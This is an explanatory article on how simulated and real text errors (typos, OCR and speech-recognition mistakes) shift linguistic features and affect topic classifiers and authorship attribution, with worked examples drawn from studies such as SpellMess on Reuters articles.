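# How artificial text perturbations change linguistic features and affect text classifiers

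## What text perturbations, linguistic features and classifiers are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, and libraries use them to assign subject headings. Researchers have also built classifiers that identify a document's author, distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, or predict from a transcript whether the speaker has Alzheimer's disease.

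The texts that reach these programs often contain errors, some made by people typing and some by software. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text, confuses similar letters, and automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text, drops words or puts in wrong ones. A perturbation is a change of this kind that alters the surface of a text but not its correct label. For example, a favourable review with three typos is still favourable. Researchers introduce perturbations deliberately, in known amounts, and then measure how much the numbers computed from the text change and how many more texts the classifier gets wrong. These two effects often do not increase together.

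### From a text to a label

A classifier needs numbers, and there are three common ways to get them from a text.

The oldest is to compute linguistic features. *LFTK* (2023), which describes a software package for extracting them, defines such a feature as a single number that an identifiable method produces from any text. A program lines the numbers up as x₁, x₂ and so on, and the classifier learns a weight for each from a training set of texts with known labels. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give the simplest version, in which the classifier adds up the weighted features and a constant b:

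score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An S-shaped function converts the score into a probability. If the score is above zero, the probability is above 0.5 and the classifier assigns the positive label. The feature values at which the score is zero form the decision boundary.

Their worked example is a film review of 66 words and punctuation marks. It contains three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5) and two from a list of negative ones (weight −5.0). With four other features, the score is 0.833 and the probability that the review is positive is 0.70, so it is labelled positive. If the reviewer had typed "graet" for "great", the word would not be on the positive list, the score would fall by 2.5 to −1.67, the probability would drop to 0.16 and the label would change to negative. A typo in one of the two negative words would instead have raised the score to 5.83. Later experiments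 also use support vector machines, random forests (many small decision trees that vote) and small neural networks, but the input is the same list of numbers.

Word counts are a second kind of input. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs and discards the order. A naive Bayes classifier estimates from the training texts how probable each word is in each class. To classify a new text, it multiplies the probabilities of the text's words in each class by the frequency of that class, and picks the class with the largest product. It skips any word that never occurred in training, so it usually ignores misspelt words. The paper's toy example trains on five one-line reviews and then classifies "predictable with no fun". The classifier ignores "with" as unknown and uses the other three words,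 favouring "negative" by almost two to one. A typo in "predictable" would cut those odds to about 1.1 to one, and a second typo, in "no", would change the label to "positive".

The third way is to let a neural network learn its own representation. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a text into long lists of numbers that nobody designed or named. Researchers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on labelled examples. BERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments (subword tokenisation), so it can still process a misspelt word, but in unusual pieces. Researchers can also skip this training and ask a large language model for a label in a prompt.

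None of these approaches has replaced the others, at least in comparisons that used models since superseded. In *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025), naive Bayes and support vector machines beat most language models on a two-class task but were among the weakest on a three-class one. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but the fine-tuned models beat most prompted models on genre and topic. Computed features are still used in medical work partly because clinicians can read them. Heitz, Schneider and Langer (2024), in *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, note that fine-tuned language models have usually scored only slightly better there. They also combined the approaches by having GPT-4 rate each transcript from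 1 to 7 on qualities such as word-finding difficulty, then giving a random forest those ratings alongside 40 conventional features.

### Lexical and syntactic features

Lexical features describe the words of a text. The best known is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. It has an awkward property, which Voleti, Liss and Berisha (2019), in *A Review of Automated Speech and Language Features*, point out: it falls as a text gets longer, because the supply of new words runs dry while the total keeps growing. Any perturbation that shortens a text will therefore tend to raise the ratio, whatever it does to the vocabulary. Lexical density is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all words. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use of words:

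H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the fraction of the text's words that are w. A text that consists of one word repeated has an entropy of zero. The same formula works for pairs and triples of neighbouring words. A variant, conditional entropy, measures how hard it is to predict the next word from those before it.

Syntactic features describe sentence structure. Most are based on the clause, which has a subject and a finite verb, meaning one marked for tense ("is" or "fell", but not "falling" alone). Common examples are clauses per sentence and mean clause length in words. Other features count T-units. Novikova, Balagopalan and colleagues (2019), in *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power*, define a T-unit as the shortest grammatically allowable sentence that a piece of writing can be split into. In practice, this is a main clause with any subordinate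 clauses attached to it. "He fell because the stool tipped" is one T-unit with two clauses, while "The stool tipped and he fell" is two T-units.

A program can count words using little more than the spaces between them. To count clauses, it must first parse the sentence, working out which words form which phrases, and the parser can make mistakes. *Automatic analysis of syntactic complexity in second language writing* (2010) reports that Xiaofei Lu's analyser, the source of 14 widely used syntactic measures, reached very high reliability on previously unseen learners' essays. That reliability may not hold for a text with every fifth word missing.

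### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation changes a unit of text, usually a character or a word, through one of four operations. The examples below come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), which altered a collection of short questions. Its word-level insertions repeat a word, and its word-level substitutions use synonyms.

| Unit | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution | Transposition |
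|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | first → firsdt | discovered → discovred | Minister → Monister | language → lnaguage |
| Word | another name → another name name | much was a ticket → much a ticket | precious stone → valued rock | most common eye color → common most color eye |

Operations with the same name can differ in procedure. Moradi and Samwald delete a word at random. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that mainly deletes words from a list of 508 fillers, such as "also" and "actually", to preserve the important part of the text. The second method should do less harm at the same rate. For character operations, *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017) distinguishes substitution, which replaces information with random information, from transposition, which keeps all the letters and changes only their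 order.

Not all edits preserve a text's correct label. Moradi and Samwald also insert and remove "not", and expect the classifier's answer to change when the meaning does. Random word deletion can change the meaning by accident, for example by removing "not" from "not good". Moradi and Samwald therefore recommend checking word-level changes before using them as a test.

The perturbation rate is the share of words or characters altered, and it is hard to interpret without its unit. If a program alters each character with a probability of 10%, about 41% of five-letter words end up with at least one error. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the text that GPT-2, an older language model, generated from clean and perturbed input. On a scale where 0 means identical output, replacing 5% of words gave a difference of 0.21, while replacing 5% of characters gave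 0.54.

### Simulated and real errors

Random edits are easy to make and can be controlled exactly, but real errors have patterns. Typists hit neighbouring keys and swap letters. OCR almost never swaps letters, but it misreads them where the print is smudged or the paper creased. ASR mostly outputs correctly spelt words that sound similar to what the speaker said, such as "of stores" for "upstairs". These errors affect lexical features differently, because a typo usually adds a new word form to the text, while an ASR error often adds an ordinary word.

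One compromise is to simulate errors at the frequencies found in real writing. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, estimated those frequencies from corpora in which annotators had corrected people's mistakes. In four English corpora, the error rate ranged from 4.7% of tokens (words and punctuation marks) for native-speaking students to 11.7% for one group of learners. For Czech learners it reached 22.1%. Experiments that delete 40% or 60% of the words therefore go far beyond ordinary bad writing. They also found that the amount of error mattered far more than the mix of error types, though they mostly tested grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation. Some tasks were especially sensitive to one type of error, such as name recognition to wrong capital letters.

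There is some evidence that error sources overlap. In *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021), training on simulated OCR errors also helped with the kinds of errors people make. However, those human-type errors were inserted at a fixed artificial rate, so they may not be distributed as they are in real writing.

Random edits cannot reproduce class-dependent errors, which are more frequent, or of a different kind, in one class than in another. A program that deletes every fifth word treats patients and healthy speakers alike, but an ASR system may make more errors on patients' speech if illness makes it harder to recognise. The errors then carry information about the label that a classifier can learn. Heitz and colleagues removed the interviewers' speech to avoid a similar problem, because prompts such as "Is there anything else?" turned up more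 often in recordings of Alzheimer's patients.

For speech, the usual perturbation rate is the word error rate (WER). One aligns the recogniser's output with a correct transcript so that the number of edits is as small as possible, and then computes

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

If the correct transcript is "the boy is on the stool" and the output is "the boys on a stool", the output has two substitutions ("boys" for "boy", "a" for "the") and one deletion ("is"). Three errors over six words give a WER of 50%. In *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the output for a real telephone utterance has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion over 13 words, a WER of 76.9%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions add to the number of errors but not to the number of words in the correct transcript.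 If someone says "cookie jar" and the output is "could he reach a jar", one substitution and three insertions over two words give a WER of 200%.

WER gives every word equal weight and combines errors that affect features very differently. A WER of 20% could come from deletions, which shorten a text, or from substitutions, which don't. Evaluators also commonly remove "uh" and "um" before calculating WER, so the result would not show whether a transcript had lost them. Heitz and colleagues kept these hesitations in their transcripts because hesitant speech may be a symptom.

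### A worked example

The sentence "The boy is on the stool and the stool is falling" has 11 words, 7 of them distinct, and two clauses. The table compares it with two altered versions, one with a "stool" changed to "stol" and one without the second "is".

| | Original | "stool" misspelt once | Second "is" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Distinct words | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
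| Entropy (bits) | 2.66 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| Clauses | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean length of clause | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

The misspelling adds an eighth "word" and makes the vocabulary look richer than it is, but the sentence still has two clauses if the parser treats "stol" as a noun. The deletion also raises the type-token ratio, but only because it shortens the text, and entropy hardly changes. The deletion affects the grammar more, because "the stool falling" has no finite verb. By the definition above, the sentence now has only one clause, and the mean length of clause nearly doubles. An actual parser might analyse the broken sentence differently, which would be another source of feature shift.

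### Measuring feature shift and performance loss

A change of 0.09 in the type-token ratio and one of 4.5 words in clause length are on different scales. To compare them, Novikova and colleagues express both in standard deviations:

z = (altered value − mean of unaltered texts) / standard deviation of unaltered texts

This is the feature shift. Suppose unaltered texts have a mean type-token ratio of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The misspelt sentence, at 0.73, then has a z of 2.6. But the original sentence already had a z of 0.8, because the formula compares a text with the average unaltered text, not with its own original version. A single text's z-score therefore combines the effect of the error with how unusual the text already was. Averaging over a whole collection removes the second part, since the unaltered texts have a mean z of zero.

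Performance loss is the drop in a score between unaltered and perturbed text. Three scores recur in the experiments.

Accuracy is the share of texts labelled correctly. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If 90 of 100 speakers are healthy, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate but misses all 10 speakers who are not.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of texts in the class that are given the label. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores across classes. The useless classifier has an F1 of 0.95 for the healthy class and zero for the other, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

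AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the scores a classifier uses to assign labels. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a perturbation lowers every text's score by the same amount, many labels may change and accuracy may fall sharply, but AUC stays the same because the ranking does. Two experiments on the same errors can therefore report different drops in performance only because they used different metrics.

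### Clean and matched training

The loss of accuracy also depends on the classifier's training data. In clean training, researchers train the classifier on unaltered text and test it on perturbed text, which mimics a classifier already in use that encounters typos. In matched training, they perturb the training and test texts in the same way to measure how much usable information the perturbed text still holds. Novikova and colleagues used matched training, and repeated the training and testing at each level of word deletion. Matched training can even raise accuracy if the errors differ between classes, because the classifier learns to use those differences.

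A model can also be trained on one kind of error and tested on another. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), each word in the training text had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of four artificial errors, while the test texts contained real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories and corrected essays. This is harder than training and testing on the same kind of error, and closer to practice, where nobody knows exactly which errors will appear.

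### Why features can move and labels stay put

If a classifier adds up weighted features, a perturbation changes its score by w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₙΔxₙ, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and Δxᵢ is the change in that feature. The predicted label changes only if this sum moves the score across zero.

The classifier may ignore, or nearly ignore, the feature that a perturbation changes. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a linear model with three features whose target depends on only two, so the third can change by any amount without effect. The earlier film review comes close to this. One of its six features is the logarithm of the review's length, with a weight of 0.7. Deleting 45 of the 66 words and punctuation marks, but none that the other features count, lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.03. The score is still positive, so the label stays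 the same, whereas a single typo in "great" flipped it.

Changes in features the classifier gives weight to may cancel out, so that the text moves parallel to the decision boundary. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, the model adds two features. One ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data and the other from 1 to 2, and in the new data these ranges are swapped. Each feature shifts by the full width of its range, but the distribution of predictions stays the same. Linguistic features are prone to this because so many are calculated from the same counts. In the worked example, losing one verb halved the number of clauses and nearly doubled their length.

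Retraining can also correct for a uniform shift in a feature. If a perturbation raises the type-token ratio of every text by 0.1, matched training only has to adjust the constant b to restore the classifier's performance. Retraining cannot fully restore performance if the perturbation scatters the values at random until the classes overlap.

Conversely, a change that matters may not show up when each feature is examined separately. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples of two unrelated features, then 50,000 more with the features slightly correlated (0.2). Standard tests on each feature alone detected no change. But the target was the product of the two features, and each feature's contribution to the model's predictions had clearly changed. A table of z-scores, one per feature, would not show this kind of change.

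Learned representations have no named features to list, so researchers compare a model's internal activations or its confidence instead. These measures disagree too. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of GPT-2's input, random tokens (the words or word fragments that the model processes) and random whole words changed the generated text about equally, by 0.58 and 0.57. But the model's prediction error on the input rose from 3.9 on clean text to 8.6 with random tokens and only 7.4 with random words.

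## Misspelled news articles and topic classifiers

In an early study, *How Much Noise in Text is too Much*, Agarwal, Godbole and colleagues (2007) misspelled from 0 to 100% of the words in news articles and measured how often topic classifiers still chose the right subject. They were surprised to find that misspelling 40% of the words made almost no difference.

The study dates from a period, ending in about 2010, when most text on the web was fairly well edited and few researchers worried about misspellings (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*). Its classifiers count words, and its result does not apply to pretrained models such as BERT, which typos harm far more. But the study compared clean and matched training on the same articles and listed the words that still indicated the topic after the misspelling.

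The accuracies below come from the version submitted for anonymous review and may differ in detail from the published ones. Two later accounts of the published paper, by Sperduti and Moreo and by Apostolova and Kreek (2018, *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies*), report the same main result.

### How SpellMess misspells a word

Agarwal and colleagues wrote SpellMess, a program that simulates typing errors. It reads two configuration files. The first is a keyboard matrix, which stores the layout of the keys and lets the program work out how likely each wrong key is. A typist can hit any of the eight surrounding keys by mistake, but the two neighbours in the same row are more likely. The second file sets the probability that a word gets an error and divides the errors among five types: insertion, deletion, substitution, transposition and duplication of a letter.

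With an overall probability of 0.25 and a probability of 0.2 for each error type, SpellMess picks a quarter of the words at random and misspells each in one of five equally likely ways. In a sample sentence about a merger of two Japanese banks, "bank" becomes "bnk" by deletion, "bakn" by transposition and "babk" by substitution. The rate is per word, so long words are no more likely to get an error than short ones.

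The sample also suggests that the true misspelling rates were lower than the settings. Of its 28 words, 5 are misspelt at a setting of 40%, 15 at 70% and 20 at 100%. A single sentence could fall short of 40% by chance, but at 100% every word should be misspelt. Most of the eight words still spelt correctly at that setting have only one or two letters. The percentages below are the settings.

### The articles and the classifiers

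The main test material was Reuters-21578, a collection of news-agency articles from 1987 sorted by subject. The articles had been proofread, so SpellMess added almost all the errors in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues used the ten largest classes and, separately, a version with 90 classes. An article can belong to several classes. In *The Reuters-21578 benchmark corpus, ApteMod version*, Williams reports averages of 1.235 classes per article and about 148 articles per class for the 90-class version. The second collection, 20 Newsgroups, has about 20,000 messages spread evenly over 20 online discussion groups. These messages were unedited and have a wider vocabulary.

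Agarwal and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM for text usually adds up weighted word counts, much like the film-review classifier in the previous section, but it chooses the weights so that the decision boundary leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. For ten classes, the researchers trained ten SVMs, each separating one class from all the others. The SVMs used every word, while naive Bayes used only the most informative words, and the researchers varied how many.

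They reported micro-averaged accuracy, which pools all the decisions, so large classes count for more than small ones.

### Accuracy with clean and matched training

The table gives the SVMs' accuracy in per cent.

| Words misspelt | 10 classes, clean training | 10 classes, matched training | 90 classes, clean training | 90 classes, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
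| 40% | 85.1 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| 70% | 81.4 | 84.8 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 39.3 | 83.5 | 38.3 | 75.9 |

Trained on clean text with ten classes, the SVMs lost 1.1 percentage points at 40% misspelling and 4.8 at 70%. At 100% they lost 46.9, which may leave them little better than always choosing the largest class, since the classes are very unequal in size. The 90-class results followed the same pattern but fell sooner. Very small differences in the table are not meaningful, since the two 90-class figures at 0% differ by 0.1 even though neither involved any misspelling.

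In the matched results at 100%, nearly every word was wrong, but the ten-class SVMs still reached 83.5%. This was possible because the same program had misspelt both the training and the test articles, and there are only a few ways to misspell a short word. If all five error types and all positions in a word are equally likely, one in ten misspellings of "the" is "teh", because the word has two pairs of neighbouring letters that can be swapped. "Agriculture" has ten such pairs, so each swap accounts for only one misspelling in fifty. "Teh" therefore appears often in the training articles, and the classifier can learn a weight for it as for any other word. The 83.5% shows that SpellMess's errors are learnable, but a different typist or program would produce other forms.

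Matched training also has a drawback, because misspelling the training articles splits each word's count among several variants. With 90 classes and a 40% misspelling rate, it was slightly less accurate than clean training. For naive Bayes on ten classes, Agarwal and colleagues found that misspelt training text generally made the classifier slightly worse. The loss of accuracy was greatest when the classifier could use only a small number of words. With 5,000 to 10,000 words, it could still learn enough patterns even at a 70% rate. On this evidence, someone who has clean training text and expects moderate misspelling in the articles to be classified has little reason to add errors to the training text. The results for 20 Newsgroups followed the same pattern at lower accuracies.

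### Articles read aloud to a speech recogniser

Agarwal and colleagues also tested errors from speech recognition. They had 200 articles read aloud, 20 from each of the ten classes. The readers were three Indian speakers, according to Godbole and Roy (2007) in *Reuters Transcribed Subset*. An IBM speech recogniser transcribed the recordings with a word error rate of 66.67%. Naive Bayes classifiers trained on clean articles were only slightly less accurate on the transcripts than on the originals.

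The transcript of the bank sentence suggests why. "Sumitomo Bank Ltd" became "soon", and "Heiwa Sogo Bank" became "high were so woman", but "profitable bank", "merger" and "financial" were transcribed correctly. The recogniser mostly lost names, which are weak clues to the topic, and kept ordinary business vocabulary. ASR errors could in principle do more harm than typos at the same rate, because naive Bayes may count a wrong but real word such as "woman" as evidence instead of skipping it. With only 200 articles, each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point, so the experiment can rule out a collapse in accuracy but cannot measure a small loss precisely.

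### Information gain under misspelling

To find out what the classifiers still had to work with, Agarwal and colleagues ranked words by information gain. This is the amount by which uncertainty about the class falls, on average, once one knows whether a text contains the word:

IG(w) = H(C) − [P(w) × H(C | w) + P(not w) × H(C | not w)]

H(C) is the entropy of the class, computed from the class shares in the same way as word entropy in the previous section. H(C | w) is the class entropy among texts that contain the word w, and H(C | not w) is the class entropy among texts that do not.

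For example, suppose 50 of 100 articles are about grain, so that H(C) is 1 bit. "Wheat" occurs in 40 of the grain articles and in none of the others. Articles with the word are all about grain, so their entropy is zero. The 60 articles without it include 10 about grain, which gives an entropy of 0.65. The information gain is 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits. If each of the 40 articles uses "wheat" only once and 40% of those occurrences are misspelt, the correct form remains in 24 articles. Its information gain falls to 0.30 bits because it appears in fewer articles, although all of them are still about grain.

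Much the same happened in the real articles. These are the five top-ranked words in the ten-class Reuters training set at each rate, with their information gain.

| Rank | 0% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lt (0.371) | cts (0.222) | cts (0.133) | teh (0.104) |
| 2 | cts (0.276) | lt (0.168) | wheat (0.094) | cst (0.091) |
| 3 | net (0.199) | net (0.146) | trade (0.088) | te (0.090) |
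| 4 | wheat (0.162) | wheat (0.134) | tonnes (0.086) | cs (0.089) |
| 5 | shr (0.141) | trade (0.113) | teh (0.085) | thhe (0.075) |

"Cts", "net" and "shr" come from company results, which Reuters printed in an abbreviated style. One begins "Shr 34 cts vs 1.19 dlrs". "Lt" is probably left over from the code for the "<" sign that stood before company names.

At 40%, eight of the ten highest-ranked words were the same as in the clean articles, but all eight had lower information gain. At 70%, "teh" was also in the top ten. At 100%, all ten were misspellings, some of topic words ("cst" and "ctts" for "cts", "oli" for "oil") and some of "the". A misspelled "the" may help identify a topic because company results are written in a clipped style that rarely uses the word. Even the highest-ranked of these misspellings had lower information gain than the tenth-ranked word in the clean articles.

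The list for 20 Newsgroups changed in the same way. "Windows" and "god" were at the top at 0% and 40%. At 100%, "gdo" and "gd" were at the top, and "thta" and "taht" appeared further down.

These lists describe misspelt training text, so they are most relevant to matched training. They also help to explain the results with clean training, because they show that many articles still contained the original topic words at 40% and 70%. This fits Yang and Pedersen's finding in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (1997) that a word's information gain correlates strongly with the number of documents that contain it. The most informative words are mostly common, so many correctly spelt occurrences remain even when many others are misspelt.

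### Why repetition protects a label

Repetition within an article helps too. A simple calculation, which is not in the 2007 paper, gives an idea of how much. If a telling word occurs k times and SpellMess corrupts each occurrence independently with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − pᵏ

For a word that occurs five times, the probability that at least one occurrence remains intact is 0.99 at p = 0.4, 0.83 at p = 0.7 and zero at p = 1. The accuracy of the SVMs trained on clean text followed a similar pattern. It changed little at 40%, fell modestly at 70% and collapsed at 100%.

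The Reuters figures fit this explanation in another way. Between 0% and 40%, "tonnes" lost 10% of its information gain, "trade" 12% and "wheat" 17%, while "shr" lost 35%. An article about the wheat harvest is likely to repeat "wheat", but a report of a company's results may contain "shr" only once.

A classifier adds up evidence from many words, so it can still work when it loses some occurrences of a telling word, or even all of them. If it ignores misspelt words, misspelling 40% of the words removes on average 40% of the evidence for each class. A total of +10 in favour of "wheat" falls to about +6, which still gives the same label. Only articles close to the decision boundary are likely to change label.

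This protection is weaker for short texts. A text message or one-line complaint may contain the word that indicates its topic only once, and the chance that the word stays intact is 0.6 at p = 0.4 and 0.3 at p = 0.7. A small training corpus causes a similar problem, because it has too few examples of each word for the classifier to rely on other words when one is misspelled. Agarwal and colleagues expected even a little misspelling to hurt classification in that case, but did not test this.

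The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but systematic errors are not. If a writer always types "weat", or a speech recogniser doesn't have a name in its vocabulary, all five occurrences are lost together. If 40% of writers have that habit, the word survives in 60% of articles, however often each article repeats it. But systematic errors are the easiest for a classifier to learn if the training texts contain them.

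SpellMess picks words at random, so most of its errors fall on words that matter little to the topic. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) compared random corruption with corruption of the words that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, and found that the targeted corruption reduced accuracy more. A spammer who disguises the words a filter relies on would therefore do more harm than SpellMess's random errors suggest.

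### Contact-centre texts and inconsistent labels

Agarwal and colleagues also tested their classifiers on contact-centre texts, which contained real errors. The messiest were agents' hurriedly typed summaries of about 25,000 calls to a telecommunications company, with phrases such as "BILL NOT RECD". The cleanest were probably emails to a financial services company. Customer comments from the feedback forms of three other businesses fell between the two.

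If spelling had been the main problem, the call summaries should have given the worst results. They gave the best.

| Texts | Classes | Naive Bayes accuracy | SVM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call summaries, broad classes | 7 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Call summaries, detailed classes | 100 | 82.6% | not reported |
| Emails | 50 | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| Customer feedback, three businesses | about 10 to 40 each | 58.3%, 47.9% and 47.6% | 59.1%, 53.0% and 47.8% |

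The number of classes does not explain this order either, since the call summaries did well even with 100 classes. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the poor results for customer feedback mainly to label noise (wrong or inconsistent labels). The classes overlapped, and staff had no consistent procedure for choosing among them. At one business, two experts labelled 200 comments and relabelled them a week later. The labels were not reproducible 53% of the time, and the same expert failed to repeat their earlier choice 35% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels has no stable target to learn, although exact agreement was harder to reach because the experts could give a comment several labels.

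The comparison is only suggestive, because the comments were also short and often ambiguous, and nobody corrected the spelling or the labels to see which would raise accuracy more. Sperduti and Moreo's reading that real misspellings did less harm than artificial ones is also hard to accept without correctly spelt versions of the same texts for comparison. Real errors could plausibly be easier to learn, though, since agents and customers tend to share abbreviations and common misspellings.

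Label noise can also distort the measurement, because a correct prediction counts as an error if the test label is wrong. Apostolova and Kreek examined this by training on damaged texts and testing on clean ones, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They simultaneously cut some training texts short, mixed irrelevant passages into others and switched some of the labels. At a noise level of 50%, half the texts lost half their length, half received irrelevant text, and half the labels in half the classes were switched at random. They also duplicated texts and gave the copies conflicting labels.

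They then compared each classifier's accuracy on the clean test set with its accuracy on held-out parts of the damaged training set. Accuracy on the clean set averaged 11% higher at 25% noise and 25% higher at 50% noise. For an SVM on 20 Newsgroups, the differences were 16% and 43%. A company that evaluates a classifier on its own noisy records may therefore underestimate how well it would do on clean ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of bad text from that of bad labels, and it did not include misspellings.

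### Later tests with simple classifiers

More recent experiments have found similar robustness in classifiers that count pieces of words as well as whole ones. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) trained one on 1,145 short customer-support messages with 12 topics. It used words and character n-grams (short runs of neighbouring letters) and gave less weight to those that occur in many texts, a scheme called TF-IDF. After training on clean text, it was 88.2% accurate on unaltered messages, 87.2% with 5% of characters edited and 87.7% with 15%. If errors fall evenly, editing 15% of characters damages about 56% of five-letter words, which is within the range that Agarwal and colleagues tested. A fine-tuned neural model's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 77.4%.

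Short messages repeat few words, so the character n-grams probably helped. "Password" contains six three-letter sequences, and "passwrod" still has three of them: "pas", "ass" and "ssw". A classifier that counts only whole words would lose all the evidence from that word. However, the test used only 195 messages, which a language model had written and labelled.

The same method also worked on Greek papyri. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) tested how many wrong characters a classifier can tolerate when sorting papyri by document type. A classifier based on runs of one to five letters had a macro F1 of 0.909 on clean transcriptions. It kept at least 90% of that score until 12.5% of characters were wrong, a rate at which about half of all five-letter words would contain an error.

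## Character recognition errors in scanned text and authorship attribution

SpellMess imitates typing errors, which usually affect one letter at a time. OCR software makes other kinds of errors, some of which change where words begin and end. OCR errors matter most to people who study old books and newspapers, because an uncorrected scan is often the only digital text available. Some of these researchers try to identify who wrote a text, and they rely largely on words unrelated to its topic.

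### How scanning errors differ from typing errors

About 80% of spelling mistakes are a single edit away from the intended word, according to *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016). Many OCR errors need more than one edit to correct, because the software confuses groups of letters with similar outlines. For example, it may read "m" as "iii", or "ri" as "n". It can also misread the layout of a page with several columns. The mix of errors depends on the typeface, the print quality and the OCR program.

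Hill and Hengchen (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis*, compared the OCR text of more than 2,000 eighteenth-century books with versions typed by hand. Many errors came from the long s (ſ), an old form of "s" that looks like an "f". The software turned "west" into the rare word "weft". It also turned "same" into "fame" so often that "fame" became one of the 20 most frequent words in the OCR text, not counting function words such as "the" and "of".

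Each type of error affects the basic counts differently.

| Error | Example | Number of words | Mean word length | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread letters, not a real word | the → tlie | same | changes slightly | usually rises |
| Misread letters, a real word | same → fame | same | often the same | often the same |
| Split word | conduct → con duct | rises | falls | often rises |
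| Joined words | the south → thesouth | falls | rises | often rises |

In the eighteenth-century books, OCR split words more often than it joined them. Excluding punctuation and numbers, the OCR version had 75.4 million words and the keyed version 72.7 million, but the number of letters was almost identical. Mean word length therefore fell from 4.52 letters in the keyed version to 4.36 in the OCR version. Fragments such as "con", "tion" and "ing" were among the 500 most frequent strings.

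The number of distinct words rose much more, from 750,000 to 2.7 million. Yet when Hill and Hengchen calculated three measures of vocabulary diversity, none indicated how bad the OCR was. One possible reason is that strings that never occur in the keyed books make up only 6.8% of the OCR words, or about 15 per page, so ordinary differences between books may hide their effect.

OCR errors affected punctuation more than letters. The OCR version had about four times as many punctuation marks, digits and similar characters as the keyed one. The software can split a sentence by reading a speck of dirt as a full stop, or merge two sentences by missing a real one. Either error changes sentence length and the number of clauses per sentence, even if every word is correct. Hill and Hengchen did not measure these changes because the OCR errors made a sentence-by-sentence comparison impossible.

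### Authorship attribution

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text, usually from its style. *Authorship Attribution and Optical Character Recognition Errors* (Juola, Noecker and Ryan, 2012) describes the classic case, the *Federalist Papers*, political essays published under a pseudonym in 1787–88. Scholars later disputed who had written some of them. In 1964 Mosteller and Wallace counted words in essays of known authorship and found that Alexander Hamilton never wrote "whilst", James Madison never wrote "while", and the two used common words such as "by" at different rates.

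Function words are useful because they occur in texts on any subject and writers choose them largely by habit. Short runs of characters are also useful because they reflect spelling and punctuation habits, which *CHiPS* (2026) notes are hard for authors to control consciously.

A common method is Burrows's Delta. The researcher lists the n most frequent words in the whole collection and converts each word's frequency in each text into a z-score, with the whole collection as the reference. The distance between texts A and B is the average difference between their z-scores:

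Delta(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

The method attributes the disputed text to the candidate at the smallest distance from it. Every word on the list counts equally, whether it occurs a dozen times or thousands.

### Random damage in four languages

Maciej Eder's *Mind your corpus* (2012) tested how well Delta attributes texts as the number of wrong letters increases. Eder used four collections of prose, in English, German, Polish and Latin, similar in length and number of authors. In 100 steps, a program replaced a growing percentage of the letters with other letters chosen at random. At step 15, for example, each letter had a 15% chance of replacement. The program left spaces intact, so it could not split or join words. At each step Eder ran 30 attribution tests, using the 100 most frequent words, then 200, and so on up to 3,000.

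With lists of up to 500 words, performance usually did not drop significantly even when the text was considerably damaged, and in some cases 20% of the letters could be wrong without any effect. Under the newspaper digitisation standards that Juola and colleagues cite, OCR is "poor" if more than 10% of characters are wrong. With longer lists, performance fell steeply as soon as any damage was added. The pattern was similar in most of the languages and especially clear in German, which has longer words.

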